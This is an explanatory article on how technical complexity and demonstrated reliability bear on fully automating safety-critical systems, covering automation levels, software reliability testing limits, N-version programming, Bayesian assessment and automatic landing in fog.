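# Technical complexity and reliability as criteria for full automation in safety-critical systems

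## What the two criteria mean and how they are measured

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or severe damage. Examples include aircraft controls, railway signals, pacemakers and the equipment that shuts down nuclear reactors. Engineers have automated parts of such systems for decades. A fully automated system selects an action and carries it out without anyone's approval, and its designers don't rely on anyone to correct it in time. Before engineers fully automate a system, they have to consider its technical complexity, which is how complex it is to build and check, and its demonstrated reliability, which is how reliable the evidence shows it to be.

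Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast, combines full automation with human decisions. When its instruments detect the onset of a dangerous condition, an automatic protection system shuts down, or "trips", the reactor. No operator approves the trip, and none can override it for the first 30 minutes. During that time, an operator may still decide to switch in an alternative cooling system. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) explain the delay in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a study group's report to Britain's nuclear safety advisers. Automatic control hides the first symptoms of a fault, so an operator who has to take over needs time to find out what is going on. The plant's owners therefore had to show that the protection system could work without help for those 30 minutes.

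This arrangement moves human error to the design stage because, as Littlewood and colleagues put it, less human responsibility in running the plant means more in designing it. The people who specify and program a trip system work without time pressure, but they must imagine every circumstance it will meet. The operator knows the actual circumstances but has to act quickly and under stress.

### Levels of automation

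Most systems are partly automated, and the standard vocabulary for describing them comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide a system's work into four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a reactor, these would be reading the sensors, calculating how close the core is to overheating, deciding to trip the reactor, and dropping the control rods. A designer can automate each type to a different degree.

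The degree of automation is measured on a ten-level scale that Sheridan first drew up with William Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts first, then informs the person always (level 7), on request (level 8) or only when its own program calls for it (level 9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Full automation starts at level 7 if nobody is expected to reverse the action afterwards. Level 6 is a borderline case, because the person has no real say if the time for a veto runs out before anyone could use it.

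Parasuraman and colleagues also rank the criteria for choosing a level of automation. The primary criteria are its effects on human performance, which include mental workload, situation awareness, complacency, and the loss of skills that people no longer practise. The secondary criteria are reliability, the consequences of wrong decisions and actions, and ease of integration with other systems. They rank human performance first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new coordination tasks. A very reliable aid may therefore still make overall performance worse if the person using it stops paying attention.

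That ordering makes sense where a person remains part of the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further in its 2003 design standard, *Automation*, which lets designers automate a function only if performance improves and human involvement does not fall. Read literally, the rule would forbid the Sizewell trip. When nobody supervises the system, complacency and lost skill matter much less, and the decision must be based on the secondary criteria. Human performance still matters at an earlier stage, because someone must first establish that an operator could not do the job in the time available.

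Specialists have since criticized the scale. David Kaber, an industrial engineer, collected the complaints in a paper that set off an exchange among specialists. Critics had argued that designers should not use some of the levels at all, and that a level does not identify who is responsible for the outcome. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* also quotes Sheridan himself, who doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. Kaber did not want to drop levels. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) asked for descriptions of how people actually respond at each level, to give designers more detail to work from.

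Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, thought more detail would not help. They re-examined a pooled analysis of 18 experiments and found that only four had used participants other than students. They added their own experiment to those four, using licensed reactor operators in a full-scale simulator. A higher degree of automation was associated with better routine performance in one of the five experiments, worse in another and no change in three, although the reactor operators' situation awareness improved. They also cite airlines that wrote fixed levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features on and off in combinations that don't match any fixed level. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that adjusted versions of the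 model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Five experiments are a small sample, but their mixed results are enough to show that the scale is a poor predictor of how skilled people will perform. It is still useful for stating who approves what.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects instead to using a single scale from human control to computer control, because it forces a trade-off that designers often need not make. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and recommends high levels of both for tasks that are complex and poorly understood. He also accepts high automation with little human control for devices such as airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which must act before anyone could intervene, provided they are designed extremely carefully and tested extensively. Tasks can also move towards this combination as their surroundings become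 standardised, as with a lift in its shaft. His two grounds for full automation are therefore speed and predictability, and predictability is largely a matter of complexity.

### Reliability, and why it is not safety

Reliability is the probability that a system will perform its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions. A reliability figure obtained in one operating domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to work and to which its evidence applies) may therefore not hold in another.

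Engineers express reliability in two ways. A system that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, has a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour or per mile. If the rate λ is constant, the chance of getting through t hours without failure is e^(−λt), so at a rate of one in a billion per hour, the risk of failure on a ten-hour flight is about one in a hundred million. A system that mostly waits, such as a reactor trip, has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed. Multiplying that probability by the frequency of demands gives the frequency of unprotected events. If a plant needs its trip system once a year and the system fails once in 10,000 demands, an unprotected event will happen about once in 10,000 years, or roughly one in a hundred million per hour. This rate is low partly because the plant rarely needs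 the trip system, whereas an aircraft depends on its flight controls continuously.

A system may need several reliability figures because it can fail in different ways. A reactor trip, for example, can fail to act when it should, or it can act when it should not, which is less dangerous but still undesirable. A single figure for the whole device would not distinguish between these failures.

Littlewood and colleagues argue that probability applies to software failures because nobody knows which inputs a program will receive next, or which untried inputs will trigger a fault. This holds even though a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault.

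Every such figure has a degree of confidence, which expresses how strongly the evidence supports it. About 4,600 consecutive demands without failure support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, because a less reliable system would have less than a 1% chance of completing that run. Demonstrated reliability depends on this confidence and is distinct from a system's actual reliability. Software in hundreds of airliners has run for years without failing, so very high reliability is attainable, but the people who approved it had to decide before that record existed.

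Safety is freedom from accidents, and it is a property of the larger system. Littlewood and colleagues use an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to distinguish it from reliability. A household fuse fails perhaps once in a million or ten million years, but people fit the wrong fuse, or replace a blown one with copper wire, about once in a thousand years. Making the fuse ten times more reliable would therefore barely reduce the danger. Accidents can also happen when every component works as specified, if the specification overlooked a dangerous combination.

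Whether a system has a safe state also matters. A safe state is a condition, such as a stopped train or a shut-down reactor, that the system can enter when something may be wrong and that removes the danger. If one exists, designers can make most faults lead to it, though this causes some unnecessary stops. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, so its designers have to foresee undesirable events one by one.

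### Numerical targets

Regulators base the required reliability of a system on the consequences of its failure. In aviation, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance for large aircraft, links the severity of a failure to an allowed probability. Much of the rest of industry uses IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) depend on the risk involved.

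| Scale | Class | Effect of failure, or rank | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, well within the crew's abilities | 10⁻³ per flight hour or less |
| Aviation | Major | Significant loss of margin or extra workload | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less |
| Aviation | Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less |
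| Aviation | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 | Least demanding | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 2 | | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² per demand |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per demand |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | Most demanding | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand |

The two halves of the table use different units, so the ten-thousand-fold difference between the figures for SIL 4 and the catastrophic class does not mean that SIL 4 is less strict by that factor. IEC 61508 has a separate hourly scale for functions that work continuously.

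The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to catastrophic failures, as the International Federation of Airworthiness points out for the European rules on vertical take-off aircraft. Meeting the limit is not enough under American rules, which also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. The FAA does not use probabilities in a few areas, such as emergency exits and lighting. Evacuations can unfold in so many ways that it sees no means of calculating the probabilities, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations.

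Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on November 13, 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new text, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), adds artificial intelligence to its scope for clarification, but limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance.

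### Complexity, and what it does to evidence

Complexity has no accepted unit of measurement. Researchers have proposed mathematical measures with mixed success, but none quite captures how far a design exceeds anyone's understanding, which is what worries an assessor. It helps to distinguish between complexity in the requirements, the program and the environment.

Requirements are what people want the system to do. Every added function is another chance to misunderstand the plant, the user or the hazard, and many serious design faults start as such misunderstandings. These are hard to catch later because most tests compare the program with its specification, and so miss errors in the specification itself. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input covered, has the same limitation. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that relied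 on software for its safety functions, massively overdosed six people, who died or suffered severe injuries. Littlewood and colleagues think its programmers could probably have prevented this if they had received a complete account of how the machine could fail and how operators might misuse its controls.

The length of a program gives a crude idea of how much there is to get wrong. The software of SACEM, a French train control system, runs to about 20,000 lines. The Sizewell protection software has 100,000, with about as much again in configuration data, and a telephone switch can exceed ten million. For comparison, an average novel has around 10,000 lines and is easier to read. The task doesn't account for all of a program's complexity. Sizewell's software grew more complex partly because its makers wanted to reuse it in future plants, which made it harder to analyse. Even extra functions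 unrelated to safety make assessment harder, because an assessor must show that they cannot interfere with the safety functions.

A system's inputs come from its environment. Littlewood and colleagues imagine a modest system with 50 sensors, each giving a reading on a 100-point scale. It has 100⁵⁰ possible inputs, and testing one per second would take about 10⁹² years. Many of those combinations could never occur, but engineers can misjudge which ones. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because guidance software reused from Ariane 4 encountered accelerations that Ariane 4 had never produced. The software may well have been correct for the older rocket. In a reactor, by contrast, engineers know fairly well what demands a trip system will face and how often, so its tests provide stronger evidence.

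Engineers in other fields also cannot test every case, but they can usually infer from one case how similar ones will behave. A bridge that has carried 10 tonnes will normally carry 8. A program that handles one input correctly, however, may fail on a very similar one. Replacing a part of the bridge with a stronger one normally leaves the bridge at least as strong, whereas a repair to a program can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Engineers at an American telephone company once left a change to their switches untested because they thought it was too small to matter, and it brought down long-distance service on the eastern seaboard for several hours. Often the only safe course is to reassess the changed program as if it were new.

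Large programs can still be reliable in use. Over two years in the 1990s, the US telephone network, whose switches each ran millions of lines of code, was available more than 99.999% of the time, and software errors caused only 2% of the downtime. Much of the code was there to detect errors and recover from them, and the network could route traffic around a failed switch. Adding complexity for the sake of safety can therefore be worthwhile. A system's complexity is a less certain guide to its performance than to the difficulty of showing, before it enters service, that it will perform well enough.

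### The safety case

The safety case is the document that has to show this. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It covers the hazards, the measures against them and the reasons to believe those measures will work. British nuclear regulators expect the operator to keep it up to date for the life of the plant, and to show in it that the risk has been cut as far as is reasonably practicable. This means the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

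No single kind of evidence is conclusive for software, so assessors prefer a safety case with several "legs", such as a record of how carefully the programmers worked, a mathematical analysis of the code and a long series of realistic tests. The legs support each other only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If the analysis and the tests both rely on the same mistaken specification, their agreement is weak evidence. Littlewood and colleagues caution that independent assessors, who guard against conflicts of interest and narrow views, mostly examine the same evidence as the first team, so their opinion does not count as another leg.

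## What testing alone can prove: the NASA calculation of 1993

Realistic testing is the easiest kind of evidence in a safety case to turn into a reliability figure. Assessors run the system as it will run in service, count the failures and calculate a rate. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out how long this would take for software on which lives depend from second to second, such as an aircraft's flight controls. They concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that it would take far longer than anyone could wait, even with the usual methods of shortening the tests.

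### Waiting for a failure

Butler and Finelli assume that every input has the same small probability p of causing a failure. If the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt). The program therefore behaves like any other system with a constant failure rate, here equal to Kp.

The 1993 NASA calculation used a target failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. This is a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is ten times looser, at one in a billion per flight hour, but even that corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 114,000 years.

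Running several copies at once divides the expected wait for a first failure by the number of copies. The wait is about 11,400 years with 100 copies and 114 years with 10,000, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Even after such a wait, one failure would be weak evidence about the failure rate, because random failures can come early or late. At 95% confidence, the true mean time to failure could be anywhere from about a quarter to 40 times the copies' combined running time.

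### Counting tests without a failure

Testers can avoid waiting for a failure if they fix the number of tests in advance and accept the system only if it passes them all. A system that fails on demand with probability p passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the testers want to claim, with confidence C, that the system is no worse than p. They need enough tests that a system exactly that bad would have at most a 1 − C chance of passing them all:

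(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the smallest sufficient number, rounded up to a whole test:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests needed for 95% confidence | Tests needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

For small p, the formula gives about 3/p tests at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about half as many tests again, while demonstrating a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many. At one test a minute, 46,050 tests take 32 days and 4.6 million take almost nine years. For a system that works continuously, the calculation uses hours instead of tests. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours at 95% confidence takes about three billion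 hours without failure, or 342,000 years.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in this sense does not mean a 95% probability that the system meets the claim. To be likely to pass, a system must be much better than the claim. One that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has only a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 28,000 demands.

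The formula holds only if the tests are independent and their inputs occur in the same proportions as in service. Testing a thousand near-copies of one situation adds little to testing it once. If the testers overlook a rare but dangerous situation, they cannot learn how the system handles it from any number of successes in other situations.

The system must also stay the same throughout testing. If it changes, the count of tests starts again from zero unless the assessors can justify carrying over the old results. Finally, the testers need a correct way to judge every result. Engineers call this an oracle, and with thousands or millions of tests it is usually another program. If the people who wrote the oracle misunderstood the requirement in the same way as the people who wrote the system, the oracle will accept wrong answers.

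### Removing faults and extrapolating

Programmers repair the faults that testing finds, so the program should improve as testing goes on. A reliability growth model is an equation fitted to this improvement. It predicts the failure rate after the latest repair. If the prediction were trustworthy, testers would not have to start testing again with each new version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In program A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the data fairly well, with each repair cutting the failure rate by about three quarters. Flight control software typically reads at least ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so the one-in-a-billion target allows a failure probability of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the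 line continued that far, A1 would meet the target once its programmers had removed 23 bugs.

Testers would first have to find the bugs. Each bug on the line causes failures about a quarter as often as the one before, and bug 23 would show up about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, the expected wait for that bug is about 340,000 years. The waits for the other five programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures hold only if the line stays straight far beyond the data, and nobody could check that without running the tests the model was meant to replace.

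Faster testing helps only if the system receives few inputs in service. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system gets one input a day, testers could expect a first failure at the one-in-a-billion level in 1.3 years. At one input a month, it would take 16 days. Real-time control software does not have such long gaps between inputs. Even for a system with one input a minute, tested at a thousand times its normal speed, finding the last bug needed in A1 would take 42 years according to the growth model.

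### Writing several versions

Hardware engineers can get very high reliability from ordinary parts by using several of them. If three computers have separate housings and power supplies, their breakdowns are largely independent, and the system can rely on any two that agree. N-version programming, a form of design diversity, applies the same idea to software. Separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, every version runs on each input, and the system acts on the majority answer.

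If the versions failed independently, voting among them would solve the testing problem. Suppose that each of three versions is wrong on one input in a million, a rate that testers can establish. The vote fails when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours, far longer than anyone had tested it. Without independence the calculation does not hold, and Butler and Finelli put the probability of failure in an hour anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

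Testers also cannot confirm that versions fail independently at the rates that matter here, although an experiment can disprove independence. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, independent failures would coincide roughly once in ten billion hours. If they actually coincided once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still reveal no coincidence, and the testers might overstate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

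An earlier experiment had already shown that less reliable programs do not fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported on 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each student worked alone from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The sets differed so that a common test would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs each program produced per input with those of a carefully tested reference program.

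Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to the software blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

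About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Programs from different universities shared faults, so local teaching could not explain them. People working separately seem to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

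The programs were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately. Other researchers' experiments also found dependent failures. Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

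Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the initial 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the trios never failed. This is a useful gain, but the paper's figures imply that an average trio of independent programs would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

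Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their common faults came from ambiguity in the specification. The distinction matters because a clearer specification would remove some faults, but not those caused by the difficulty of the geometry.

### The limits of other evidence

Testing is only one part of a safety case, and other evidence might make up the shortfall. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, examined this possibility in another 1993 paper. They considered growth models, testing, redundancy and good engineering practice, and argued that each could support only limited claims. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high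 dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument and found its basic message still valid.

Good practice is the hardest kind of evidence to quantify. IEC 61508 recommends stricter methods for more critical software, but in 2011 its users had still not agreed on what reliability they could claim from following them. No one collected figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that careful development and proof aim to leave no faults. These methods therefore support a probability that the program is perfect, which is different from a limit on its failure rate.

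Some engineers conclude from these limits that estimating software failure probabilities is a waste of effort and invites self-deception. Others have used the 1993 arguments to defend DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, which set out development practices without requiring anyone to demonstrate a failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both views. They argue that deciding which practices give better assurance still requires comparing the probabilities that the resulting systems will cause accidents. If the calculation shows few grounds for confidence before deployment, they consider that a benefit of doing it.

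They also point out that their paper set no fixed limit, although other writers often cite it as setting a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability that assessors can establish depends on the system, which may be a few lines of code or a national air traffic network, and on the technology for testing it. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt about these tests is whether the simulator and the oracle can be trusted.

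### Modest targets

Many safety functions can tolerate failure rates much higher than one in a billion hours. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), a researcher at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers should quantify software reliability wherever they can, even if the figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten. Ashmore imagines a system containing a program whose mechanical backup fails at a rate of 10⁻², and a separate component that fails at 10⁻⁵. If engineers give the program an absurdly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹, the separate component appears to be the main danger. But if they can justify only 10⁻² for the program, it and its backup fail together at about 10⁻⁴, and that pair needs attention first. An unrealistic figure can therefore lead engineers to spend money and effort on the wrong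 part of the system.

Ashmore's test equipment ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, including the time to check the answers. At that rate, a 32-core machine would complete the 4.6 million tests for a one-in-a-million claim in under eight minutes. It could also try every possible input to a small enough program. For example, a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible inputs, which the machine could test within a day. Testing every input removes the need to estimate from a sample, but testers can still be wrong about what the program should do.

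The argument is convincing for small programs that respond to separate demands. It applies less well to programs that carry information over from one input to the next, because testers may not know which internal state they are testing. Programs that run continuously are harder still, since supporting a claim of at most one failure per million hours would take 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore concedes is barely plausible. If the program only has to trigger a safety action in certain situations, testers may be able to test all of those situations instead, but they must separately consider what happens when the program acts unnecessarily.

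### Combining tests with prior belief

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with other evidence. An assessor begins with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. If the tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the assessor treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure is only one half, and the chance of a million is about one in a thousand. To conclude after this test that the system has even odds of lasting a million hours, the assessor would have to have believed something close to that beforehand.

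Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution, and a prior they choose for mathematical convenience may include assumptions that nobody has evidence for. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below some value. Infinitely many prior distributions fit such a belief. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable result, and the assessor claims only that result.

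In the simplest case, the assessor has prior confidence a that the system is so reliable that it would almost certainly pass every test. The worst use of the remaining probability, 1 − a, is to place it just above the largest acceptable failure probability, b. A system there is unacceptable, but has the best chance of passing among all the unacceptable ones. After n tests without failure, the assessor's confidence that the system meets b is then at least

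a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ)

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example in which an assessor is 90% confident, before testing, that the safety-monitoring software in a driverless car fails on no more than about one decision in nine billion. To be 95% confident that it fails on no more than one in 10,000, the assessor needs 7,472 tests without failure, according to the paper's formula. The classical rule requires 29,956 for the same bound at 95% confidence, so the prior belief reduces the testing by about three quarters, although the two kinds of confidence do not mean the same thing.

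A less extreme prior belief, that the software fails no more than once in 100,000 decisions, raises the number of tests required to about 8,300. The assessor's initial confidence in the belief has a far larger effect. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 29,400 tests, almost as many as under the classical rule, and one who starts at 95% needs none. The number of tests required therefore depends almost entirely on how well the prior can be justified, which might be by the quality of the development work, verification of the design or the record of similar systems.

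The method can also show that an apparently neutral prior is too optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who wants a 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor treats every failure probability from zero to one as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure are enough. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges, and find the worst distribution that fits them. The requirement rises to 46,861 demands. Most of the reduction in required testing had come from the detailed shape of the prior within those ranges.

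Dependence between tests can weaken the conclusion further. Salako and Muhammad (2026) allow for some doubt about whether successive results are independent. Confidence then rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failure may mean only that conditions have stayed easy. A single failure can also reduce confidence so that, in the worst case, no number of later successes restores it. This can happen when the assessor knows whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, but cannot rule out that an acceptable monitor would almost never make that kind of mistake.

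Researchers are extending the method to evidence from changed conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), for example, covers driverless cars. However, the method does not reduce testing time enough for the most demanding targets. With 90% prior confidence, supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would still take at least 85,000 years of operation without failure.

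## Automatic landing in fog: setting a target and building to it

British engineers faced the limits of testing about 30 years before Butler and Finelli calculated them. Around 1960, they decided that a system for landing airliners in fog should cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. To show by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that a system met this target, they would have needed about 30 million landings without a fatal accident. Instead, they relied on a design whose probability of failure they could calculate, on simulation and on a much smaller number of real landings.

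### Landing without seeing the runway

Winter fog mixed with coal smoke could close Heathrow, the home base of British European Airways (BEA), for days at a time. After several accidents in poor visibility, the airline recognised that pilots easily misread the few lights they could see, especially while flying on instruments. It therefore had one pilot fly the approach on instruments while the other watched for the runway and took over to land only if the aircraft was in the right place. This made approaches much safer, but the second pilot still had to see the runway in time to land.

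Pilots have little time to act near the ground. On the usual three-degree slope, an aircraft is about 6,000 feet from touchdown at a height of 300 feet, and about 2,000 feet from it at 100 feet. A small course correction that takes ten seconds at 180 knots uses 3,000 feet, so a pilot can complete it from 300 feet but not from 100. European rules allow landings when pilots can see as little as 75 metres along the runway, according to Sofema Aviation Services (2023), a training company. At 140 knots an aircraft covers that distance in about a second, so asking a pilot to approve the landing at that point would add very little.

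An autopilot can follow a radio beam in any visibility. The instrument landing system (ILS) transmits two beams from the ground. The localizer marks the runway's centreline, and the glide slope marks the descent path. Early automatic systems followed both down to about 200 feet, where the glide slope became unreliable. They then held the descent steady until a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, triggered the flare. In the flare, the nose rises to soften the touchdown. The localizer kept the aircraft straight along the runway. In 1959 John Charnley, who led the government's Blind Landing Experimental Unit, reported that the automatic system landed much more precisely than pilots did.

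Alaska Airlines began using an alternative to full automation in 1989, when its pilots started landing by hand in dense fog with a head-up display, which projects guidance onto a transparent screen in front of them. The pilot moves the controls but still depends on instruments and a computer to know where to steer.

### A budget for fatal accidents

Britain based its safety target for automatic landing on the accident record of human landings. This gave designers a standard they could work to, since nobody could promise a system that never failed. In March 1960, R. W. Howard and G. S. Bishop set out what the target required of the equipment in a paper for the Air Registration Board, Britain's airworthiness regulator.

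Engineers divided the permitted risk among the ways a landing could go wrong. They used fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and work back through the events that could cause it. The probabilities of two rare events add if either is enough to cause the accident, and multiply if it takes both and they are independent. If the total permitted risk is one in ten million and there are ten possible causes, each cause's share averages one in 100 million. A fault that leads to a crash only one time in ten can occur ten times as often as its share.

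Regulators still base the standard on human performance. *CS-AWO Issue 2*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. In May 2026, the FAA replaced its *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999) with *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which uses a manual landing by eye as the comparison. A system used mainly in poor visibility must therefore match pilots who can see the runway.

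Neither regulator lets manufacturers count the system's infrequent use toward meeting the safety target. If 1% of an airline's landings were automatic, a system ten times as dangerous as the airline's pilots would raise its landing accident rate by only 9%, but passengers on those flights would face ten times the risk.

Howard later wanted to apply the same method much more widely. In *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* (1992), he wrote that the fatal accident rate of large jets had barely improved in more than 15 years, and he called for numerical targets covering aircraft, airlines, navigation and air traffic control together.

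### Keeping control after a failure

The simplest way to detect a fault is to run two autopilots and compare their outputs. If they disagree, the system can't identify the faulty one, so it disconnects and the pilot takes over. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022) calls a system fail-passive if it can do this without significantly disturbing the aircraft's path, attitude or trim. A fail-operational system can lose one part and still complete the landing. It may have three autopilots, so that two in agreement can outvote the third, or two autopilots that each have their own monitor. BEA's Trident airliner used three autopilots, while the VC10 and later Concorde used two monitored autopilots.

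The decision height determines which kind of automatic system an aircraft needs. At this height, the pilot must start a go-around (break off the landing and climb away) unless the runway is clearly enough in view. Fail-passive systems are acceptable for decision heights of 50 feet or more. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) allows them to drop out below the decision height once in 1,000 approaches, because the pilot should then be able to land by hand or go around. At that rate, the original British target would be met only if pilots crashed in no more than one in 10,000 of these takeovers.

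Landings with a lower decision height, or none, require a fail-operational system. The system's makers also set an alert height of at least 100 feet and normally no more than 300. If a redundant part fails above the alert height, the pilot goes around or reverts to a higher decision height. If the part fails below that height, the landing continues on the remaining channels. The FAA requires the system to suppress the alert in that case, presumably because a warning could prompt the pilot to intervene unnecessarily.

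The aircraft must still be able to go around from any point down to touchdown, and the pilot must be able to disconnect the autopilot. Under the FAA's criteria, a malfunction that prevents both a safe landing and a safe go-around may have a probability of no more than one in a billion. If the system detects the malfunction and warns the pilot in time to intervene, the limit rises to one in ten million, so having a pilot ready to take over relaxes the requirement by a factor of 100 at most.

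Redundancy works especially well here because the critical period is short. The FAA calculates the probability that a fail-operational system will fail over the descent from 200 feet, which takes roughly 20 seconds. Suppose each of three channels fails once in 1,000 hours. The chance that at least two fail independently during those 20 seconds is about one in ten billion. Over a ten-hour flight, it would be about one in 3,400. These figures assume all three channels are working at the start, so manufacturers must also account for hidden faults that arose earlier.

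It also assumes that the channels don't share a weakness. Even if their software differs, a mistake in the requirements can affect them all. They also follow the same radio beam, so three autopilots may agree while following a false one.

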